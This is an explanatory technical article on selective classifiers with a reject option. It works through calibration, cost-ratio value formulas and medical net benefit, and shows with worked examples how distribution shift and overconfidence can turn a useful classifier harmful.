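# How Classifiers Lose Their Value Under Distribution Shift When Errors Are Costly

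## Background: costly errors, rejected predictions and changed data

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A bank might use one to sort loan applications into likely repayments and likely defaults, and a hospital might use one to sort photographs of skin lesions into harmless and possibly cancerous. Developers usually build classifiers by machine learning. They gather training data, which consists of cases whose classes are known, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its answers match most of those classes. The classifier will still get some new cases wrong, and a wrong answer can do far more harm than a right one does good.

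Skin Analytics makes a skin-lesion classifier called DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), which England's National Health Service may use for three years while it collects more evidence. NICE, which advises the health service on new technologies, describes the process in *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*. After a referral from primary care, staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and DERM analyses the image. The algorithm does not update itself as cases come in. According to NICE's *The technologies*, DERM can run automatically, or a health professional can review its result in a "second read". NICE's *Recommendations* explains that the hoped-for gain comes from moving harmless lesions out of the urgent cancer pathway.

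DERM saves a dermatologist a few minutes with each mole it rightly moves, but a melanoma it wrongly moves may go untreated for weeks. Whether such a classifier is worth using depends on its value, which is the average benefit per case after subtracting the full harm of every error. Ignoring the classifier has a value of zero, and using it can have a negative value even when most of its answers are right.

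NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends a second read for every patient with black or brown skin throughout the three years. DERM has so far performed similarly for these patients and for the broader population, but skin cancer is rarer among them and they make up fewer of the cases to date. The same worry applies to any classifier in use, because it may no longer be worth using on data unlike its training data.

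### Confidence and the option to reject

Most modern classifiers first compute one score per class. In a neural network, the layered kind of model behind most image classifiers, these scores are the logits. A formula called softmax turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of K classes into positive numbers that add up to one:

softmax(z)_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose a classifier gives a lesion logits of 3 for "harmless mole", 1 for "melanoma" and 0 for "other cancer". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, "harmless mole", and its confidence is that probability, 0.844.

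A confidence threshold turns a classifier into a selective classifier, which can reject some of its own predictions. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) describes it as a predictor paired with a selector, which accepts a prediction only if its confidence score exceeds an adjustable threshold. A rejected case is handled as it would have been without the classifier, usually by a person. For example, a classifier might assess 1,000 skin lesions with a threshold of 0.8. If 700 predictions exceed the threshold and 665 of those are correct, coverage (the share of cases accepted) is 70% and accepted accuracy is 95%. A higher threshold might accept only 500 predictions, of which 490 are correct. Accepted accuracy would then be 98%, but a dermatologist would need to assess 200 more lesions.

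*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces most work on the reject option back to two papers by Chow. In the first (1957), Chow studied character-recognition machines, put weights on errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and looked for the system with the lowest risk. The second, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error and rejection rates.

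In the simplest form of Chow's rule, an error costs 1, a rejection costs c and a correct answer costs nothing. A prediction with probability p of being right has an expected cost of 1 − p if accepted and c if rejected, so the rule accepts it when p is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, which puts the threshold at 0.8. Above the threshold, the exact probability doesn't affect the decision, so predictions with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 are both accepted. The rule uses the true probability, but a real classifier supplies only an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are wrong.

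### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the actual frequency of correct predictions. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the intuition: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires the same match at every level p:

P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p

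No finite set of cases allows an exact check, because confidence varies continuously and few cases share the same value. The usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), gets round this by grouping predictions into bins of equal width. Within each bin one takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct predictions. ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

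ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total number of predictions. The example below uses invented figures for a ten-class classifier, with 1,000 predictions divided into three bins.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 300 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
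| 2/3 to 1 | 600 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.077. A hospital that acts only on predictions from the top bin faces the gap of 0.10, so the ECE understates the calibration error in the predictions it uses. A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that the confidence scores are useful. If a classifier assigns 0.9 confidence to every case and is right nine times in ten, its ECE is zero, but no threshold can separate its correct predictions from its wrong ones.

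### Temperature scaling

Developers can often improve calibration without retraining the model, by using held-out labelled cases to adjust its confidence. This is called recalibration, and temperature scaling is the most popular method. It divides the logits z by a single positive number, the temperature T, so that the probabilities become softmax(z/T). A temperature above 1 spreads probability more evenly over the classes, while one below 1 concentrates it on the leading class.

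With T = 2, the logits 3, 1 and 0 from the skin example become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. Confidence drops from 0.84 to 0.63, but the prediction is still "harmless mole", because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest, and softmax gives the largest logit the largest probability. Accuracy over all cases therefore stays the same, but the set of accepted cases can change. At a fixed threshold of 0.8, this lesion now goes to a dermatologist.

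Developers choose T by minimising the cross-entropy on the held-out cases, which is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Confident errors weigh heavily in this average. A case contributes 0.69 if its correct class got a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it got 0.01. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that, except in degenerate cases, there is a single best T as long as the model gets at least one held-out case wrong. If it gets none wrong, the fit pushes T towards zero and every confidence towards 1. This is a hazard with a small held-out set, where the model may get every case right by luck.

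Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature scaling for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same single parameter to test whether predicted probabilities vary too much or too little. Guo and colleagues also state that they assume the training, held-out and test cases all come from the same distribution, an assumption that matters a great deal in deployment.

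### How new data can differ

Source data come from the conditions in which developers built the model, and target data come from the conditions in which people will use it. Distribution shift is any difference between the source and target distributions. Let x be an input and y its correct class. Their joint distribution p(x, y) equals p(x)p(y|x), where p(x) is how common each input is and p(y|x) is how likely each class is given the input. It also equals p(y)p(x|y), where p(y) gives the class proportions and p(x|y) describes the inputs in each class. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

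In **covariate shift**, the inputs change but the relation from input to class, p(y|x), stays the same. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then receives cartoons, in which a cat is still labeled a cat.

In **label shift**, the class proportions change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier trained on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, it predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. The disease has become more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray.

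In **concept shift**, the relation from input to class changes, such as when the definition of a class changes. The textbook's example is soft drinks, whose names vary across the United States, so the right label for the same bottle depends on the region.

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes the difference between covariate and label shift as subtle, partly because a change in class proportions usually changes p(y|x) too. Suppose a sign on an X-ray appears in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of those without. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the sign has about a 2% chance of having it. When 5% have pneumonia, that chance is about 49%, even though the sign is just as common within each group as before. Lipton and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from causality that covariate shift suits problems in which the input causes the class, while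 label shift suits problems in which the class causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms.

Real shifts usually combine several types of change. A hospital that installs DERM in a new city may have both different cameras and a different mix of patients, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes criticism that covariate shift or label shift alone is insufficient for common tasks. Some researchers also call label shift "prior probability shift" or "target shift", while Liang and colleagues use "label shift" to mean the arrival of inputs that belong to none of the classifier's classes.

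Such an input is an **out-of-distribution input**, one of a kind that was rare or absent in the source data. The term applies to individual cases, whereas shift describes a whole population. Examples include a photograph of a tattoo sent to a skin-cancer classifier and an image from a broken camera. If the true class is missing from the list, every possible answer is wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two grounds for rejection. Ambiguity rejection covers cases where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and class, for instance because two classes overlap. Novelty rejection covers cases too different from the training examples. A confidence threshold is a natural tool for ambiguity, but it rejects a novel input only if the model's confidence happens to be low, and [shift can leave confidence high on wrong answers].

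### Why a random test split misses the loss

Developers normally estimate a model's accuracy by scoring it on a test split, a random part of their data that they set aside. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training cases, but it does not guard against shift, because the test split comes from the same source data as the training cases. A larger split makes the estimate more precise for the old conditions but still gives no information about conditions absent from the source data.

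Suppose a skin classifier is right on 95% of images from an old lens and 80% of images from a new one. If 2% of the source images came from the new lens, accuracy on a random test split will be about 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 94.7%. If the clinics that adopt the classifier use the new lens for half their patients, accuracy there will be 87.5%. A test split of 1,000 images would contain only about 20 from the new lens, so even if a developer measured accuracy on those images separately, the estimate would have a standard error of about nine percentage points.

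Sometimes the test split doesn't reveal the problem. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from sick patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it asked university students to donate blood as the healthy group. A classifier could separate the groups almost perfectly using age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease. Any random test split would have drawn its healthy samples from the same group of students, so accuracy would have been high there too.

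Using the classifier can also cause the shift. In Dive into Deep Learning's loan example, a lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes tend to repay and applicants in sneakers tend to default, and starts lending on that basis. Applicants notice, and soon they all wear Oxfords without being any more creditworthy. A test set collected before the launch could not have included applicants who changed their shoes in response to it.

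### Complexity and pretraining

Anyone choosing a classifier must also decide how complex it should be. One common measure of complexity is the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training. Guo and colleagues vary this in neural networks through depth, the number of layers, and width, the number of filters in each layer. Another measure is the flexibility of the decision boundary, which separates inputs assigned to different classes. Hendrickx and colleagues give the example of a linear model applied to a problem with a curved boundary, where more data will not help because no straight line fits the curve. A more flexible model could fit it, but such a model often needs more data and is more prone to overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the training set.

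Models with more parameters are usually, but not always, more flexible. A linear model of text with one weight for each of 100,000 words has many parameters but a flat decision boundary. The nearest-neighbour method, which assigns each new case the class of the most similar training case, can produce a very jagged boundary even though it fits no parameters.

Pretraining is separate from model size. A pretrained model has learned from a large general dataset before developers adapt it to their own task, and the same network can start from either pretrained or random parameter values. Guo and colleagues, for example, adapted networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to recognise bird species and car models. Large models are often the pretrained ones, so comparing a large pretrained network with a small network without pretraining cannot show whether size or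 pretraining made the difference.

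## Setting the costs and calculating a classifier's value

To put a number on a classifier's value, a team must decide what a correct prediction is worth, what a wrong one costs and what it costs to handle a case without the classifier. Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and recomputing the value of machine learning models*, combine these amounts with two quantities that the team can measure: the share of cases rejected, ρ, and the accepted accuracy, α. The average value per case is

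V = ρV_r + (1 − ρ)(αV_c + (1 − α)V_w)

where V_r is the value of a rejection, V_c that of a correct prediction and V_w that of a wrong one. A rejected case goes down the default path, exactly as it would have without the classifier, so Sayin and colleagues set V_r to zero. They then write the loss from an error as k times the gain from a correct answer, and use that gain as the unit of value. This leaves

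V = (1 − ρ)(α − k(1 − α))

A classifier that answers every case correctly has a value of 1.

Setting V_r to zero makes the default path the baseline for measuring the other values, even if that path costs money. *On the Value of ML Models* (Casati, Noël and Yang, 2021) gives the formula for converting raw amounts to k, which in the present notation is k = (V_r − V_w) / (V_c − V_r). Suppose a company pays staff $5 to route each customer request to the right department. Correct automatic routing costs nothing, and a wrongly routed request costs $55 to fix, so V_c = 0, V_r = −5 and V_w = −55. Compared with staff routing, a correct prediction saves $5 and a wrong one costs an extra $50, so k = 50/5 = 10.

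Model A accepts 600 of 1,000 requests and gets 18 of them wrong, so its accepted accuracy is 97% and its value is 0.6 × (0.97 − 10 × 0.03) = 0.402. Model B answers all 1,000 and gets 80 wrong, so its value is 0.92 − 10 × 0.08 = 0.12. A saves about $2.01 per request and B saves $0.60. Each error cancels the value of ten correct answers, so B's 62 additional errors outweigh its 338 additional correct answers.

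When k = 0, an error is no worse than a rejection, so there is no reason to reject anything, and the value of a model that answers every case is its accuracy. Sayin and colleagues conclude that people who choose models by accuracy are setting k to zero, often without realising it. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) instead derives accuracy from the assumption that false positives and false negatives cost the same. The two results are compatible because Flores and colleagues compare two types of error in a system that must always answer, while k compares an error with a correct answer. If no model may reject and all errors cost the same, V = (1 + k)α − k. This rises with the accuracy α whatever k is, so accuracy ranks the models correctly. But it doesn't show whether the best model is worth using, and it can rank models wrongly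 once they can reject.

### When to accept a prediction

A prediction with probability p of being correct gains 1 with probability p and loses k with probability 1 − p. Accepting it is worthwhile if

p − k(1 − p) > 0, which means p > k/(k + 1)

The threshold is 0.5 for k = 1, 0.8 for k = 4, 0.909 for k = 10 and 0.990 for k = 100. If the classifier is calibrated, the team can compare its confidence directly with the threshold. Chow's rule gives the same threshold in terms of a rejection cost c, where k = (1 − c)/c, so the earlier example of c = 0.2 corresponds to k = 4.

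The threshold k/(k + 1) is also the break-even accuracy, the accepted accuracy at which V is zero. The two uses are easy to confuse. Model A's accepted accuracy of 97% is well above the break-even figure of 90.9%, but it is an average over 600 predictions. Suppose that 500 of them have higher confidence and include 5 errors, while the other 100 include 13. Those 100 predictions are worth 87 − 130 = −43 units, and rejecting them would raise A's value from 0.402 to 0.445. Sayin and colleagues derive the threshold by setting accepted accuracy equal to it, but that equality holds only for predictions exactly at the threshold. Their result is correct, but it has to be derived by considering the next prediction to accept, as Casati and colleagues do.

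### Different costs for different errors

A false alarm about a skin lesion wastes an appointment, while a missed melanoma can kill. For two classes, Sayin and colleagues take a correct negative prediction as the unit and give the other outcomes their own multiples: k_tp for the gain from a true positive, and k_fp and k_fn for the losses from a false positive and a false negative. Each predicted class then has its own threshold:

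- accept a positive prediction if its probability of being correct exceeds k_fp / (k_tp + k_fp)
- accept a negative prediction if its probability of being correct exceeds k_fn / (1 + k_fn)

Suppose that correct predictions of either class are worth 1, a false alarm costs 3 and a missed cancer costs 50. The classifier should call a lesion suspicious when the probability of cancer is above 0.75, call it harmless when the probability that it is harmless is above 0.980 (a probability of cancer below about 2%), and reject everything in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* describes the same structure for equal error costs, where the rejected band is symmetric, from c to 1 − c. The unequal costs here shift the band towards low probabilities of cancer, because the classifier needs much stronger evidence to call a lesion harmless than to call it suspicious.

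Sayin and colleagues' formula for the total value in this setting contains a mistake. It reads

V = (1 − ρ)(k_tp N_tp + N_tn − k_fp N_fp − k_fn N_fn)

where the N terms count true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. A rejected case gets neither a positive nor a negative prediction, so the counts already exclude it, and the factor 1 − ρ discounts for rejection a second time. One could instead count the predictions that the model would have made on the rejected cases. The factor would then be right only if those cases had the same mix of outcomes as the accepted ones, but the purpose of rejection is to remove cases with more errors. A clean version per case, with counts over accepted predictions only and N the number of all cases, is

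V = (k_tp N_tp + N_tn − k_fp N_fp − k_fn N_fn) / N

With equal costs, this reduces to the original formula. The extra factor can change which model looks best. It would lower Model A's value from 0.402 to 0.241, putting it behind a model that answers all 1,000 requests with 65 errors and has a value of 0.285. The factor doesn't affect the class thresholds, because multiplying a prediction's expected value by a positive number doesn't change whether it is above zero.

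In the skin example, suppose that out of 1,000 lesions, the classifier calls 500 harmless (2 wrongly), calls 100 suspicious (15 wrongly), and rejects 400. Its value is (85 + 498 − 3 × 15 − 50 × 2) / 1,000 = 0.438. The two missed cancers reduce the value more than twice as much as the fifteen false alarms.

These thresholds are a special case of a rule that Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out for any number of classes. Let C(i, j) be the cost of predicting class i when the true class is j. For an input x, the best prediction is the class i with the lowest expected cost:

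Σ_j P(j|x) C(i, j)

Rejection fits into this rule as one more action with its own costs. The best action may not match the most probable class. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. The cost table for a well-known dataset of German loan applicants assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. But refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's money whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The table counts the lost profit of 1 as a cost when the bank refuses a good customer, but doesn't credit that profit when the bank accepts one.

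Elkan compares two groups of four applicants. In the first, the bank lends to one applicant who would repay and one who would default, and refuses one of each, so it gains 1 and loses 5, a net loss of 4. In the second, it lends to four people who all repay, and gains 4. The true difference is 8, but the table gives 6. The mistake doesn't change the bank's threshold, since either way it should lend only if the chance of repayment exceeds 5/6. But it makes the total wrong, along with any comparison with not lending at all or with a population that contains a different share of good customers. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, still uses this dataset and its five-to-one ratio.

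### Value across a range of cost ratios

Casati and colleagues recommend plotting value against the cost ratio k, and call the plot a value operating characteristic curve. If the set of accepted predictions stays the same as k changes, the curve is a straight line. It starts at the share of all cases answered correctly when k = 0, and falls by the share answered wrongly each time k rises by 1. The table gives points on the lines for the two routing models.

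| Cost ratio k | Value of Model A | Value of Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.582 | 0.920 |
| 1 | 0.564 | 0.840 |
| 5 | 0.492 | 0.520 |
| 10 | 0.402 | 0.120 |
| 20 | 0.222 | −0.680 |
| 40 | −0.138 | −2.280 |

B is better up to a cost ratio of about 5.5, and A is better above that. Each classifier's value reaches zero when the cost ratio k equals its number of correct answers per error, which is 11.5 for B and 32.3 for A. Casati and colleagues define a model's largest useful cost ratio as the upper limit of the ratios at which it has positive value on a given dataset.

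A team can usually do better by choosing a new threshold for each k. If A rejects its 100 least confident predictions once k passes about 6.7, it keeps 495 correct answers and 5 errors, and remains useful until k reaches 99. The best threshold never gives a negative value on the data used to choose it, because the team can always reject everything, but it can give one on other data. If one model's curve is never below another's over the whole range in which it is useful, it is at least as good at every cost ratio, provided the test set is large enough for the curves to be reliable.

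Casati and colleagues also use this framework to argue that recalibration can't change the highest achievable value if it keeps predictions in the same order of confidence. A threshold divides predictions by that order, so every set the team could accept before recalibration is still available afterwards at a different threshold. Recalibration does help a team that applies k/(k + 1) without tuning. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing every cancer risk from a model by ten. The order of patients stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and might decline a biopsy.

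The argument covers temperature scaling only when there are two classes. With three or more, changing the temperature can reverse the order of two cases ranked by confidence. Logits of 2.8, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.892, slightly above the 0.881 from logits of 2, 0 and −10. At a temperature of 2, the confidences become 0.670 and 0.730. Such reversals change which sets of predictions a threshold can select, so the best achievable value may rise or fall.

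Once the threshold is tuned, a classifier's value depends on how well its confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. At k = 10, the calibrated classifier from the earlier example, which has a confidence of 0.9 in every case, should reject everything, so its value is zero. A second calibrated classifier has a confidence of 0.99 in 700 of 1,000 cases and 0.69 in the other 300. It is also right 90% of the time overall, but it can accept the 700 and reach a value of 0.623. Casati and colleagues call this separation discrimination, and point out that it can improve without any change in accuracy or calibration.

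### Net benefit in medicine

Medical researchers use a closely related measure called net benefit. It applies to a choice between intervening and not intervening, such as whether to take a biopsy. The threshold probability p_t is the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor would intervene, and for N patients

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

where TP is the number of patients with the disease who get the intervention, and FP is the number without it who do. This is the value formula with "intervene" as the only prediction that anyone acts on, "do nothing" as the default path, and k = p_t/(1 − p_t). A decision curve plots net benefit against p_t, together with the results of treating everyone and treating no one.

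*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) describes a study of 100 men with raised levels of prostate specific antigen, 25 of whom have high-grade cancer. A new blood marker is high in 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25 with high-grade cancer. A doctor who would biopsy at most 10 men to find one such cancer accepts nine unnecessary biopsies per cancer found, so each unnecessary biopsy has a weight of 1/9. Using the marker gives a net benefit of 22% − 50%/9 = 16.4%, which is well above zero. But biopsying every man, which is current practice, gives 25% − 75%/9 = 16.7%, so using the marker would be slightly worse.

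The value formula leads to the same conclusion if the default is to biopsy everyone. The marker's useful predictions are then those for the 28 men it would spare a biopsy, of whom 25 have no high-grade cancer and 3 do. Missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so k = 9 and the value is (25 − 27)/100 = −0.02. Accepted accuracy is 89.3%, just under the break-even 90%. A doctor with a threshold of 20% would reach the opposite conclusion, because the marker's net benefit at that threshold is 9.5%, compared with 6.25% for biopsying everyone.

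Standard net benefit leaves out the gain from correctly withholding treatment. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) defines a second net benefit for untreated patients and adds it to the standard one. The sum ranks models in the same order as standard net benefit, but its size is hard to interpret because the treated part is in units of the gain from treating a sick patient and the untreated part is in units of the harm from treating a healthy one. The per-case formula above avoids this problem by putting all four outcomes in the same unit.

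Net benefit can also include the cost of running the test. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many tests one would be willing to do to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 30 scans, one subtracts 1/30, or 0.033, from the net benefit. The same correction applies to any classifier that costs money to run. In the routing example, a fee of 50 cents per request is 0.1 units, which would reduce A's value to 0.302 and B's to 0.02.

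### Choosing the cost ratio

Some teams can calculate k from prices, as the routing company did. Where the harms aren't financial, Vickers and colleagues recommend asking about ordinary practice, such as how many biopsies you would do to find one cancer. For a selective classifier, the equivalent question is how many correct automatic answers would make up for one wrong one. People may find it easier to name an error rate, but it has to be converted to k carefully. Someone who would tolerate at most one error in every 11 answers has a k of 10, because the other ten answers are correct.

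The wording of the question also determines which treatments to count. *Guiding treatment decisions in early breast cancer* asks how many treatments one would give to prevent one event. An answer of 20 puts a weight of 1/20 on every treatment given, including the successful one. Vickers and colleagues instead put a weight of 1/19 on only the unnecessary interventions. Both versions rank strategies identically, but using the weight from one with the counts from the other would give a wrong result.

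Vickers and colleagues show how a urologist might use such questions to arrive at a range. He would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, which is a threshold of 10%, but some colleagues would biopsy at 6% or 7%. He thinks nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, because that is about the prevalence among 70-year-olds and the infection rate from the procedure is around 4%. He also can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy at a risk above 20%. The range is therefore 5% to 20%, and researchers don't need to decide which threshold within it is right.

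Reporting a selective classifier's value over a range of k is also more honest, because people rarely know k precisely and the best model can depend on it. If the routing company knows only that k is between 5 and 20, B's value could be from 0.52 to −0.68, while A's stays between 0.49 and 0.22. A is the safer choice, even though B might turn out slightly better. Sayin and colleagues likewise advise assessing models over a range of cost ratios based on the intended uses. In their experience with business software, no product manager has given correct and wrong answers equal weight, so the range should rarely include values as low as 1.

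Flores and colleagues average the cost of a classifier's decisions over a plausible interval of cost ratios, for classifiers that always answer. Value can be averaged in the same way. If every k from 5 to 20 is equally likely and the thresholds stay fixed, A averages 0.357 and B averages −0.08. An average can hide serious harm at one end of the interval, so it is better to report the values at both ends as well. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* similarly reports the consequences of using a heart-disease model per 1,000 patients at five thresholds from 5% to 30%.

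### Where the formula can mislead

The formula gives every error the same cost, however many there are. Casati and colleagues note that this can fail when wrong answers become common, because customers lose trust or the company has to hire new staff. Suppose that the first 20 errors in every 1,000 requests cost 10 units each and any further ones cost 30. Model A makes 18 errors, so its value stays at 0.402. Model B makes 80, and the 60 beyond the limit lower its value from 0.12 to −1.08.

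Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's card-payment example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it, and refusing a payment gains $20 if it is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. The bank should approve a $100 payment if it is at least 84.5% likely to be legitimate, but a $5,000 payment only above 97.7%. An average k works only if errors are no more common among the expensive cases. Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, tested a metric based on average costs where true costs varied by case, and found that it tracked total cost well in almost all settings. This supports using the metric to rank models, but it is weaker evidence that a model's value is above zero, because a metric can correlate strongly with total cost and still put the break-even point in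 the wrong place.

The routing example also left out human mistakes. If staff misroute 5% of requests, the default path costs $5 + 0.05 × $55 = $7.75 per request. Assuming that staff are no more likely to err on the requests the classifier gets wrong, k falls from 10 to 6.1 and the break-even accuracy falls from 90.9% to 85.9%. However, the relevant human error rate is the rate on cases the classifier accepts, because staff handle the rejected cases with or without the classifier. Accepted cases tend to be easier. If staff misroute only 1% of them, k is 8.9, and a team that used the overall error rate would set its threshold too low.

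Net benefit also depends on people acting on the result. Vickers and colleagues give the example of an anxious doctor who recommends a biopsy despite a low predicted risk. If staff at the routing company recheck every accepted prediction, the classifier may prevent few errors and save little time, so the company has to measure the whole process to find the classifier's value.

Finally, the cost of a rejection may depend on how many there are. Before the company installs Model A, it has enough staff to handle all 1,000 daily requests. But it only saves money if it then reduces its staff, perhaps to a level that can handle the 400 requests A normally rejects. If A later rejects 600 a day and makes 12 errors on the 400 it accepts, the formula gives a value of 0.268. If each of the 200 requests beyond capacity also causes a delay costing 2 units, the true value is −0.132, even though A's accepted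 accuracy is still 97%.

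## How changed data turns a useful classifier into a harmful one

The value formula shows how much a classifier loses when its accepted accuracy falls. It can be rearranged as

V = (1 − ρ)(1 + k)(α − k/(k + 1))

Value equals coverage (1 − ρ), times 1 + k, times the margin by which accepted accuracy exceeds break-even accuracy. If coverage stays the same, each percentage point of accepted accuracy lost lowers value by 0.01 × (1 − ρ)(1 + k). The factor is 1 + k because an answer that changes from correct to wrong subtracts k and no longer adds 1.

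Model A, the routing classifier, accepts 60% of requests, so at k = 10 each percentage point of accuracy it loses on accepted requests lowers its value by 0.066. If that accuracy falls from 97% to 90%, its value falls from 0.402 to −0.06, and the company goes from saving $2.01 per request to losing $0.30. At k = 1, the same drop in accuracy lowers the value only from 0.564 to 0.48.

| Cost ratio k | Value at 97% | Value at 90% | Points of accuracy A can lose before its value is zero |
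|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.564 | 0.480 | 47.0 |
| 5 | 0.492 | 0.240 | 13.7 |
| 10 | 0.402 | −0.060 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 0.222 | −0.660 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.042 | −1.260 | 0.2 |

A higher cost ratio shrinks the margin and increases the harm from each additional percentage point of error. Model A's 3% error rate could triple before the model became harmful at k = 10, but at k = 30 it could rise only to 3.2%.

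### Why harm requires overconfidence

Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily make a classifier harmful. If A's confidence fell along with its accuracy, it might accept only 300 requests and get 9 of them wrong. Its value would be 0.201, half of what it was but still positive. A classifier that is calibrated on the target data and uses the threshold k/(k + 1) can't have a negative expected value, because each prediction it accepts has an expected value of at least zero. In *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models*, Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg (2015) call this level of calibration "moderate" and show that, for clinical risk models, it guarantees decisions that are no worse than the default.

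The converse is also useful. If a classifier with that threshold has a negative value, its accepted accuracy is below k/(k + 1) while its average accepted confidence is above it, so it must be overconfident on the cases it accepts. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, derives the equivalent result for net benefit at a threshold t:

net benefit = s/(1 − t) × (r − t)

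where s is the share of patients above the threshold and r is the share of those patients who have the disease. With t = k/(k + 1), the factor 1/(1 − t) equals 1 + k, and this becomes the formula above. Hoessly adds that r is an observed figure, so a small sample can show a negative value by chance.

Calibration matters most at the decision threshold. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that, if the event rate rises with the score, a risk model has the highest net benefit among all its recalibrated versions if and only if it is calibrated at that threshold. At k = 10, a team needs to know whether a confidence of about 0.909 is accurate on the new data, which a low average calibration error doesn't guarantee.

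When a classifier is overconfident on new data, its confidence may stay high while its accuracy falls, or may no longer tend to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Either or both can happen when the class proportions change, when the relation between inputs and classes changes, or when a class appears that wasn't in the training data. Covariate shift can have the same effect if the classifier learned the relation poorly for the inputs that have become common. Changing the confidence threshold helps only if correct answers still tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

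### Accuracy falls but confidence stays high

Suppose customers start describing their problems in unfamiliar words, and Model A still accepts 600 requests but gets 60 of them wrong. Coverage is still 60%, so a team that monitors only coverage won't notice the problem. If the model still tends to be more confident in its correct predictions than in its wrong ones, the 300 most confident predictions might contain only 6 errors. A higher threshold that accepts only those 300 would raise the value from −0.06 to 0.234. This recovers more than half of the original value, but the company needs labelled requests from the new conditions to find the right threshold.

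Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in satellite and aerial images in *Beyond Accuracy*. They compared 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial imagery, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. The researchers kept each encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its output, using four datasets. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

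Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under level-3 cloud and 15% under level-5 cloud. Confidence fell much less, and almost every classifier became more overconfident as the images got worse. On clean images, expected calibration error was below 0.04 both for the encoders trained on satellite or aerial imagery and for those trained on photographs. Under level-3 cloud, it reached 0.40 for the first group and 0.24 for the second.

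Lehmann and colleagues also counted wrong predictions made with confidence above 0.9 on images where the corruption had moved the encoder's output by more than the median distance. These errors made up an average of 9.9% of test images across the 15 pretrained encoders. A confidence threshold of 0.9 corresponds to k = 9, so these errors alone would lower the classifiers' average value by 0.89 units per image. To offset this, the classifiers would have to accept and correctly classify at least 89% of all images, but their average accuracy was only about 84% even on clean images. Their average value must therefore be negative. The count leaves out confident errors on images whose encoder output moved less, so it is a lower bound on all confident errors.

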